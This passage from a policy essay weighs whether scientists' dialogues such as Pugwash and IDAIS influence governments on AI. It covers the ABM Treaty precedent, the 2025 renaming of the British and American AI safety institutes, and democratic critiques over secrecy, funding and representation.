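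This works only if the other side suspects that the academic is not speaking in a purely private capacity. Evangelista and colleagues describe how members of the American Pugwash delegation at times kept in close touch with the White House so that foreign scientists would take them seriously. The State Department sometimes worked against such ties. In the early 1960s, it barred members of an official arms control advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash auspices. A participant is of little use for testing a position without some official contacts, but is hard to disown if those contacts are very close.

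Participants may later enter government and take the ideas with them. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960, shortly before both joined the Kennedy administration, Wiesner as the president's science adviser. This is probably the strongest route to influence when it happens, because nobody has to persuade the official. It is also the hardest to plan, and it is difficult to tell whether the meeting changed the person's views. The best-known IDAIS signatories to make such a move, such as Fu Ying and Sana Khareghani, went in the opposite direction, joining after they had left government posts.

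The remaining route is reassurance, which Guest and colleagues saw as the main use of a published readout. An example with made-up numbers shows when learning that the other side is worried would change a government's decision. Suppose two countries each choose between caution and racing. If both are cautious, each gets 4. A country that is cautious alone gets 0, and a country that races gets 3 whatever the other does. If a government thinks its rival will be cautious with probability *p*, caution gives it 4*p* on average, which is more than the 3 from racing only if *p* is above three quarters. A dialogue that raises its estimate from 60% to 80% would therefore move it from racing to caution, even if its preferences stayed the same.

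If racing against a cautious rival is instead worth 5, because winning alone is better than sharing, then racing is the better choice for every value of *p*, and reassurance doesn't help. Much of the disagreement about AI dialogues is about which of these situations governments think they are in. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control will think it is the first, since nobody wins by building a system that nobody controls, while an official who sees AI mainly as a source of military advantage will think it is the second. Even in the first situation, a joint statement shows only that the other country's experts are worried, and its government may not be.

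### Pugwash and the missile treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 is the main precedent because an unusual idea lay behind it. American strategists came to think that anti-ballistic missile systems, which try to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, were dangerous, even though defending one's own cities sounds harmless.

Their argument began from deterrence, in which each superpower refrained from attacking because the other could hit back. Suppose one of them builds a defence that could stop 50 warheads but not 1,000. It would be little help against a full attack, but much more useful to a country that strikes first and destroys most of its enemy's missiles on the ground, because only a few would come back. Seeing this, the enemy will build more missiles so that enough get through, and in a crisis it may feel pressure to fire before it loses them. Limiting defences can therefore make both countries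 safer.

In *The Emergence of Cooperation*, one of the studies that Haas introduced, Adler (1992) argues that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared international understanding of nuclear arms control. The two superpowers had never fought a nuclear war, so their leaders had no experience to learn from. Their expectations depended on theories and models that technical experts supplied.

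The Americans used Pugwash to take the argument abroad. In January 1964 Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper against missile defences at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. The Soviet scientists did not at first accept the logic of mutual deterrence. Evangelista wrote in the 2019 forum that their American colleagues "worked hard to persuade them" that limits on missile defence would preserve each side's ability to retaliate.

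Soviet leaders took longer to accept limits on missile defences. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to agree to them. Kosygin angrily refused, saying that defence was moral and attack was not. Within a few years, Soviet negotiators were themselves proposing extensive limits. The treaty the two governments signed in May 1972 allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site, far too few to stop a large attack.

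Evangelista (1999) argues in *Unarmed Forces* that Soviet scientists took the American argument home, where it helped change policy because it came from respected figures with access to officials. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* also says that the scientists' change of position contributed to the treaty.

Evangelista had better evidence than most earlier writers because he used the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry. He found a report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, particularly valuable. But Millionshchikov wrote it in September 1972, four months after the treaty, to justify continued government funding for the group. The report is useful evidence of what a well-placed participant thought officials would believe about Pugwash, but people requesting funding tend to overstate their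 own impact.

### How much the treaty owed to scientists

Both governments would have had good reasons to limit missile defences even if no scientist had mentioned stability. Nationwide systems would have been expensive, and nobody was confident that they would work, because an attacker could add decoys and warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors.

The Soviet Union also had a strategic reason to want a limit on missile defences. The United States announced its own system in September 1967, and the Nixon administration went ahead with a revised version in 1969. A Soviet planner who expected to lose a race in defensive technology would have wanted to stop it.

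The timing alone does not show that the scientists' discussions changed the Soviet position. That position changed after 1967, when the two countries' scientists had been arguing about missile defence for several years, but the American system was also becoming a real prospect then. McNamara had also put the scientists' argument directly to Kosygin, so it could have reached Moscow without Pugwash. Minutes showing Soviet leaders using the argument about stability among themselves would be much stronger evidence than the order of events.

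Rani examined Evangelista's account claim by claim and found the influence on participants easier to support than the influence on their government. Rani thought it about as likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits anyway as that the scientists' concerns were important in swaying them. If the scientists did matter, it was because leaders already inclined towards a limit had a "window of opportunity" in which extra support could make a difference. Rani also thought Pugwash had little or no influence on the accompanying agreement on offensive missiles, which may have done more than the treaty to slow the arms race.

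Despite this, Rani concluded that the case proved track 2 diplomacy could have "very large effects". One reader correctly replied that this did not fit well with an even chance that the scientists made no decisive difference. The case can support a large expected benefit, because even a modest increase in the chance of such a treaty is valuable, but it doesn't prove that the large effect happened.

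Another reader, a doctoral student studying the history of arms control, warned against choosing a case because it succeeded. Rani answered that a few big successes may account for most of the value of track 2 talks, so it makes sense to ask how big the biggest was. That is a reasonable way for a donor to think, but it doesn't show how many other dialogues achieved nothing, which a donor would also want to know.

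Other researchers have also been cautious. The subtitle of *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996), a study of Pugwash and the treaty, includes the words "historical success". Two years later, Kubbig (1998) wrote that newly examined sources showed the importance of Pugwash as a place to communicate, but also its limitations. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, writes that the privacy of the conferences is one reason their history is hard to research.

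On this evidence, American scientists probably changed the minds of some Soviet scientists, who plausibly helped change Soviet policy. Nobody has shown that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have failed without them. Support for limiting missile defenses also did not last, since the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### What carries over to AI

Adler's explanation of why leaders listened applies well to AI. No one has lived through a catastrophic loss of control over AI, so leaders must rely on theories, models and experiments to think about one. Governments are also at least as uncertain about AI as they were about missile defence. The risk is shared, because an AI system that escaped control in one country could harm another.

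The argument that experts want leaders to accept about AI is less specific than the case against missile defence. That case concerned one kind of weapon and led to one recommendation, which negotiators could express as a number of interceptors. The Beijing red lines alone cover five dangers, some of them in vague terms, so an official who accepts the whole argument still has to work out what to limit.

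Private meetings may also add less than they once did. When Pugwash began in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. American and Chinese AI researchers now read the same papers and attend many of the same conferences. A dialogue on AI can still bring them together with people who know how governments work, but they usually have other ways to exchange technical arguments.

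Like the Soviet participants, Chinese participants today have close ties to their government. Such ties make it easier for scientists to reach leaders, and a centralised state can act quickly once its leaders accept an idea. But these ties also let the state influence the scientists. Krige notes that China's government controlled its Pugwash delegation to pursue state interests, although participants were meant to attend as individuals. Chinese experts may sign a statement because they have persuaded officials, because officials have approved the text, or for neither reason.

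In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) think nuclear arms control is a useful model for military AI but list several differences. AI changes faster than nuclear weapons did, so a technology may have changed before negotiators finish. The ABM Treaty came eight years after the Udaipur paper, which is a very long time in AI.

Verification is also harder for AI. Under a later treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside, and did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would reveal whether an AI system will cause harm. They also say that AI, unlike a missile, is digital and can advance in small laboratories. That is only partly true of frontier AI, which needs large numbers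 of specialised chips that an inspector could in principle count. The inspector would then know how much computing power a country has, but not what it has trained its models to do.

Perhaps the biggest difference is that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI. The experts Ebner and colleagues surveyed rated companies lowest of all the groups in AI governance, mainly because of their profit motive and lack of transparency. Yet companies have essential expertise and control the models. The experts trusted academic researchers and civil society groups more, but thought they lacked the power to shape the outcome.

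This gap may increase officials' demand for independent advice, since they have reason to doubt what a company tells them about its own product. It also means the professors most able to give such advice may not have seen the newest systems. Ebner and colleagues recommend bringing in the people who build the models instead of the policy staff companies usually send. That would improve the technical discussion but somewhat reduce the independence that makes the experts credible.

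It also changes whom the participants have to persuade. A Soviet physicist who accepted the argument against missile defence had to convince one government, while an American AI researcher may have to convince a government and several competing companies, some of which know more about the newest systems than the officials who would regulate them.

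## The case that governments use experts when it suits them

Sceptics think officials usually decide what they want first and look for experts afterwards. This can happen whenever governments hear from many experts and choose whom to listen to, even if ministers aren't cynical and the scientists are right. If ten groups recommend ten different policies and a minister adopts the one already planned, the group that recommended it will look influential, and its members may believe they persuaded the minister. Anyone who studies only that group will find meetings, briefings and then a matching policy, just as they would if the group had persuaded the minister.

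If the sceptics are right, policy should change when political priorities change, even if the experts' advice stays the same. British and American policy on AI safety changed direction in 2025, which makes that year a useful test.

### Three uses of expertise

The political scientist Christina Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, distinguished three reasons why a public body might want expert knowledge.

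Instrumental use, the familiar kind, is when officials don't know how to solve a problem and change what they do because of research. For example, a government agency might test a new AI model, find that it helps users make a pathogen, and get the developer to fix it before release.

Legitimising use is when a public body gains authority by being seen to consult experts, whatever they tell it. A government might invite Turing Award winners to a summit to show that it takes AI seriously, then act on little of their advice.

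In substantiating use, officials look for expert support for a position they already hold. For example, an official who wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China could quote scientists' warnings about dangerous AI, while one who opposed regulation could quote the same scientists' admission that the evidence is uncertain.

*The return of the expert* (Boswell, 2020), which discusses the Covid-19 pandemic, says that a government can treat scientific advice as an "insurance policy", because it can blame the advice if things go wrong. A government that had its own specialists test an AI model before release could likewise blame them if the model later caused a disaster.

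Boswell expected instrumental use mainly in bodies that the public judges by results, and legitimising use in bodies judged by what they say and decide. Substantiating use is likely where a policy is contested and the opponents agree that evidence should settle it. AI policy looks prone to both symbolic uses, legitimising and substantiating. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a policy prevented, so people tend to judge officials by their announcements. AI policy is also heavily contested.

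Officials treat research differently in each of the three uses. Those who need it to do their jobs will follow it closely and won't care whether anyone knows. Those who want authority will publicise it widely, though few of the staff who write policy may read it. Those who want support for their position will choose disputed topics and publicise the findings that help them.

Boswell looked for these traces in the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002, officially to supply research for EU policy. The network published a study on the reception of asylum seekers after the relevant directive was already in force, and few policy staff knew of its work. Boswell concluded that its main function had been to give the Commission authority. The case shows that symbolic use exists, but not how common it is. Boswell chose the network because symbolic use was likely there,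 and expected national governments to care more about practical results. Within the Commission, the network's managers stressed its practical value, while senior officials were more interested in support for the Commission's preferred policies.

### Offering officials what they already wanted

A paper on a different subject contains a friendly version of the sceptics' argument. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, reported on a British workshop about using research on people's relationships with AI in policy. The 13 participants came from universities, regulators, think tanks, civil society and the private sector, and discussed why the AI safety community had been so successful, citing the growing number of national AI safety institutes and the recurring summits.

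The paper concedes that public fascination with existential risk may have helped, but mainly credits "strategic alignment with policymakers' preferences and priorities". Officials like numbers, and safety researchers offered them evaluations that score a model's capabilities. Officials also want to know what to do, and the researchers could tell them to require red-teaming. Finally, the researchers proposed adding to existing testing standards, which is much easier than adopting a sweeping new law.

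Pi and colleagues meant this as a lesson for other researchers. A sceptic would say that officials picked the experts whose work suited them, which would also explain what governments left out. The Venice signatories wanted states to be able to forbid training or deployment until independent experts had approved a safety case. The British and American governments instead got measurements without having to confront the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute has no legal power even to make companies share their models. Its American counterpart relies on voluntary agreements.

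The workshop is weak evidence for this explanation, since 13 people were discussing why another group had succeeded. The explanation is also incomplete, because an official who likes numbers can't ask for a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons until someone has thought of that test. Officials' preferences probably do more to explain which proposals governments adopt than where those proposals came from.

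Choosing proposals this way can also make policy worse. Pi and colleagues note that critics say benchmarks miss the real risks and allow gains in capability to be misrepresented as gains in safety. A government that adopts a test for convenience may learn little about the danger it was worried about.

### Who influences whom

Supporters of scientists' dialogues have seen the danger too. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argued that such dialogues can take some of the politics out of AI safety, partly because scientists are more comfortable than politicians with admitting uncertainty. It cited the Beijing meeting of March 2024 as an example. But it warned that policymakers can "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" independent expertise, and that some scientists bring their own political bias. The benefit and the risk of co-option are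 connected, because a scientist's reputation for being above politics makes their support valuable to politicians.

Governments can reframe expert statements more easily when the wording is vague. Kimmel notes that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable". That phrase can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology industry and security against foreigners. If a consensus statement uses similar language, each government can say that the scientists agree with it.

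The Chinese government may influence the Chinese participants more than they influence it. Officials in Beijing could use a dialogue to find out what American experts fear or to make China look cooperative. One test is whether Chinese participants ever sign requests that would require China to give something up.

The London statement of April 2026 suggests that Chinese scientists do not only repeat what suits Chinese industry. The release delays it proposed would matter most for open-weight models. When the AI Security Institute, the British testing body, compared leading open-weight models with closed ones, its examples were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese companies. Andrew Yao and other Chinese scientists signed the statement even though the delays would have burdened those companies. Still, the Chinese government has its own reasons to keep hacking tools from criminals,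 and a non-binding text commits it to little.

### The hawks' objection

Some American hawks argue that the talks themselves help China. As Kimmel, who favours talks, describes their case, Beijing has an incentive to concede little, and long negotiations preserve the status quo, which is often what it wants. Meanwhile, they argue, it can present itself as a responsible power and hold off binding rules.

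Earlier dealings between the US and China support the hawks. In 2015 the two governments agreed not to knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement was short-lived. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a line meant for crises, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

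Unofficial dialogues make it even easier for governments to look responsible. A government can host foreign scientists and praise their red lines without promising anything. Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm in Beijing in 2024, for example, but this did not bind them to any action.

Kimmel replies that these points are fair but don't show that cooperation is hopeless. Both governments would suffer if terrorists used AI to make biological or chemical weapons, so they could start by sharing information on such threats, which would require little of either, and do more if that goes well. They can leave disputes over export controls to their economic talks.

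Also, delay hurts the United States only if the country gives something up while it waits. Washington can keep its chip controls and test its own companies' models while American professors talk to Chinese ones, so it loses very little if an unofficial dialogue achieves nothing. The hawks' objection is stronger when officials cite talks as a reason to postpone other measures. Kimmel thinks both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, so either could use talks this way.

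### What changed in 2025

In February 2025, Paris hosted the AI Action Summit, part of the series that began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. The organisers had dropped "safety" from the title. US vice-president JD Vance told the other leaders he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later, on 14 February, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

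In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised that the institute's work "won't change". That was mostly true, but the institute gained a team on criminal misuse and was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the plan to work with the laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. The UK institute would also no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the institute's 2023 mandate, which had included social harms.

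The institute continued to test frontier models. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, its pre-release tests had found dozens of vulnerabilities by November 2026. It also published research on how chatbots persuade people, a topic beyond a narrow idea of security. Much of this looks like instrumental use.

The American change went further. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had come in "under the guise of national security". The new centre would be industry's main contact in the government, assess rivals' AI systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries. It would still test models under voluntary agreements, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That wording favours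 these risks over loss of control, which nobody can fully demonstrate before it happens.

Observers disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under the new name.

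Carvao was right about the centre's priorities, and MacKenzie was right about its testing. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the centre, listed five focus areas. Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, one was about tracking competition with China, and the other two were secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. But the centre also made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported.

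Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the Trump administration had adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in 2026, although some experts found it more aspirational than accurate. Lawler (2026) described the label in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* as part of an effort to shift the narrative. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

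According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has no permanent leader. It has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the government could soften findings to please the industry, while others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and attention.

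Other American testing is also secret. A June 2026 executive order created a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. According to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents breached several companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework in September.

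By Boswell's indicators, this secrecy is evidence against the government using experts for show, since experts can't lend legitimacy without an audience. But outsiders also can't tell whether officials act on the results or release only the convenient ones.

### Had expert opinion changed?

The International AI Safety Report that Bengio led came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and it still treated loss of control as a serious possibility. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) cited the report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Kyle had just taken "safety" out of the institute's name, but he was still relying on one of the scientists' most alarming claims. The Shanghai signatories sounded more worried in July than the group had the year before.

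Kyle also gave a technical reason for more work on security, saying that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. The reasons for dropping bias were administrative and political: other programmes in the department dealt with it, and the change matched "public expectations". Lutnick cited no new evidence about risk in his statement. Neither government said that scientists had become less concerned about catastrophe, so politics explains most of the change in tone and priorities. In the United States the obvious cause is the new administration. Britain's government had been in office since July 2024, but its announcement emphasised economic growth much more than any new finding.

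The experts' own requests then moved in the same direction. The London statement focuses on misuse, which is close to how both governments had framed the problem a year earlier. The signatories may have reached this focus independently, from new evidence about cyber capabilities. But if they chose it because governments would listen, officials influenced the experts.

It is harder for sceptics to explain why the two institutes survived. Both governments could have closed them, but both kept testing models for dangers that safety researchers had stressed. Sceptics can answer, perhaps correctly, that the governments cared about national security anyway, but they could say something similar about almost any outcome. To test the claim, a historian would need records of what officials wanted before they heard from the experts.

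## The case that AI policy should not be set by invited experts

Democratic critics of expert dialogues ask what entitles a few dozen unelected people to help decide how governments treat a technology that affects billions of others. They don't need to settle how much governments listen, because their objection applies only if the dialogues shape policy. If officials mostly take advice they already agree with, a private meeting of scientists does little harm.

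Critics make five complaints: the people AI affects are absent, the proceedings are secret, the agenda favours catastrophes over present harms, funders and companies have a stake in the result, and most countries are not represented. Addressing one complaint may not resolve the others. Publishing a transcript, for example, does not give an excluded country a say. Several of the best-documented cases come from government and UN meetings rather than from dialogues such as IDAIS, but the complaints apply to both.

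### The people AI already affects

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals published an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wrote that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their examples included workers fired by an algorithm and people unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode.

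One reason to invite people affected by AI is that they know things the experts don't. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety researcher at the London School of Economics, made this argument about a UN-linked commission in 2026. She thought that civil society groups working with marginalised people are the quickest to hear from those whom AI harms (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The other reason is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, even if they have nothing new to add. Organisers can learn what affected people know through good research and consultation, but that doesn't satisfy this right.

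The British government replied that it was addressing other harms through existing work and that the most capable systems needed their own summit. Its guest list also included critical research groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. In a speech on the summit's opening day, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that even this speech tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI".

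Workers can vote out a union but not a research institute that studies them, so the guest list only partly answers the letter's argument. But that argument is stronger for some topics than others. Software that fires people affects a group that is easy to identify and often has an organisation to speak for it. An engineered pandemic would affect everyone, and elected governments have a better claim to speak for everyone than any campaign group does. Even critics who want wider participation have not settled what form it should take. Stanford Ethics in Society reported on a workshop whose participants noted that community advocacy groups were missing from much work on AI safety, but left open what role such groups should have.

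### Closed doors in the Senate

In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of his AI Insight Forums to educate senators. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and Bill Gates among the guests. Liz Shuler, president of the union federation AFL-CIO, and Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms, also took part, so the forum had a somewhat better mix of participants than Bletchley.

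The main complaint was secrecy. Schumer closed the forum to the public, and the senators who attended could not ask questions or make remarks. Republican senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress would invite "all the biggest monopolists in the world" and then shut the public out.

The German Marshall Fund thought it useful for lawmakers to sit and listen sometimes, and meeting in private lets them ask basic questions without looking uninformed. But the rule against questions removed most of the benefit of privacy, and the chief executives could have read their prepared remarks in public. In Schumer's defense, Senate committees were still holding public hearings on AI.

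IDAIS has a better reason for privacy, because its participants come from rival countries. A Chinese scientist who doubts Beijing's policy, or an American who thinks export controls are a mistake, may say so only if nobody will repeat it with their name attached. This is a reason to keep who said what private, but it does not explain the Venice organisers' silence about their funders and their choice of guests. A dialogue could also still publish a list of the points on which participants disagreed, without names. Officials who read a consensus statement cannot currently tell whether a request had enthusiastic support or was nearly dropped during drafting.

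### What Asilomar left off the agenda

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms. The year before, leading researchers had asked their colleagues to pause some of these experiments. The participants agreed to resume most of them, with precautions that depended on the estimated danger. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab, and some experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

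The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained a few months later that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The complaint about privacy was a little unfair, since reporters attended, though they had agreed not to publish until the meeting ended.

The complaint about policy has held up better. In *CRISPR Democracy*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) criticised Asilomar for defining the problem too narrowly. The scientists had concentrated on accidental escapes from laboratories, but the bitter public dispute that later arose over genetically modified crops was largely about organisms that companies released on purpose.

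Paul Berg, the meeting's main organiser, later defended the agenda on practical grounds. The participants had three days, barely enough to assess the laboratory risks, and expected society to deal with the other issues as those came closer. The meeting dealt well with the laboratory risks. The feared accidents did not happen, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules within a few years. Wider participation might not have produced a very different answer. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused some of the research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents examined it, and the board recommended letting it continue with extra safeguards.

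The same dispute over the agenda now divides people who work on AI. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that the technical agenda was inadequate even for future dangers, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it, could limit them. For example, a model might pass every laboratory test and still cause harm because a hospital bought it to replace the staff who would have caught its mistakes.

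Others think widening the term "safety" muddles different problems. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes the investor Mike Solana, who called it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to put the survival of civilisation in the same category as diversity in AI-generated pictures. Solana has a point about expertise, since someone who can test a model's knowledge of virology may know nothing about discrimination in lending. That is a reason to hold several meetings, but it doesn't show that governments should listen mainly to one of them.

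*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) suggests the more neutral rule of judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, instead of drawing arbitrary lines between kinds of harm. This rule could still put catastrophic risks first if the chance of catastrophe is high enough. However, someone has to compare the harms, and participants in a dialogue limited to extreme risks are poorly placed to do so.

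The evidence that focusing on catastrophic risks draws attention away from other concerns is mixed. Britain's decision to drop bias from its institute's work looks like what the critics feared, but the IDAIS scientists had not asked for it.

### Who pays for the advice

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. According to the summary of the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Schumer's three main partners on AI legislation, the senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow, in Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight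 from OpenAI, to which Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million in 2017.

Many of Politico's sources called this a conflict of interest. Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. The arrangement was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay for such fellows.

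The influence was not as covert as Lazzaro claimed. Open Philanthropy had itself announced the 15 members of the first class, who worked on AI or biosecurity, and Open Philanthropy (2022) listed a grant of $2,869,940 for that year's fellows. The grant was also small compared with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. But spending is an imperfect measure of influence here, because fellows work inside the offices that lobbyists have to visit.

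The Horizon Institute for Public Service took over the fellowship. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Zwetsloot said that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts choose what to work on, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot argued that government needed independent expertise because the country could not rely only on companies to govern AI.

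Ben Buchanan, an academic who advised the Biden White House on AI, gave a similar answer to later criticism in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. He said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and he pointed out that Donald Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

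These replies address the worry that donors give orders, but a more plausible worry is that a foundation can pay people who already agree with it, and so doesn't need to tell anyone what to think. Horizon was also still getting money from its original donors. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, another organisation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation.

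Open Philanthropy also funded the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that IAPS, which published the 2023 guide for dialogue organisers, was funded by the think tank Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy had given Rethink Priorities $2.7 million to study AI governance. Money from the same source therefore helped pay for a dialogue's organiser, the institute that wrote the organisers' guide, and staff in offices that might receive the resulting proposals. There is no evidence that the donors dictated any statement, but an official who hears the same advice from all these people should not count it as several independent opinions.

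The direction of the financial interest is harder to determine. Some of the groups Matsakis described wanted limits on the development of advanced models or tighter controls on chip exports, which would cost AI companies and chipmakers money. But strict licensing can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic. The Washington Examiner reported that he moved this stake, then worth roughly $500 million, to charity in 2025.

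That removes much of the personal conflict, but it doesn't make the funding independent of the industry. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that its next $40 billion a year depended on two stock market listings. If so, money to study the dangers of AI will be most plentiful when investors are most optimistic about AI companies. The foundation has at least made its political work more visible. In July 2026 it appointed its first managing director of public policy, whose job covers US AI policy and government relations (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026).

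Politicians can also misuse the objection. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the Trump administration attacked effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which many of these donors belong, for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the administration called this a distraction from growing public concern. Knowing who paid for a warning is a good reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show the warning is false.

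### Chief executives beside heads of state

IDAIS draws mostly on China, North America and Europe, so most of the world's countries have no one at its meetings. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which has a very different membership. The commission's co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Brookings counted about 44 members, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

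Africa has more policymakers on the commission than any other region, according to *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026). The American and Chinese governments have no seats, although companies from both countries do. The commission therefore does better than the scientists' dialogues on representation of countries.

The commission did much worse at including civil society. In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), sent in the week of the commission's first meeting, more than 45 organisations and experts objected to the apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation. They included the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists. They said international bodies too often invite such groups "to observe rather than participate", or to comment once others have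 set the priorities. They wanted independent seats on the commission and a regular way to contribute to its work.

The ITU seems to have changed its public description of the commission. One version of *About the Commission* says that it brings together leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". What appears to be a later version leaves out civil society and adds that new commissioners will join to broaden the range of perspectives. That may prove to be a real concession, but adding members after the first meeting is close to what the letter criticized.

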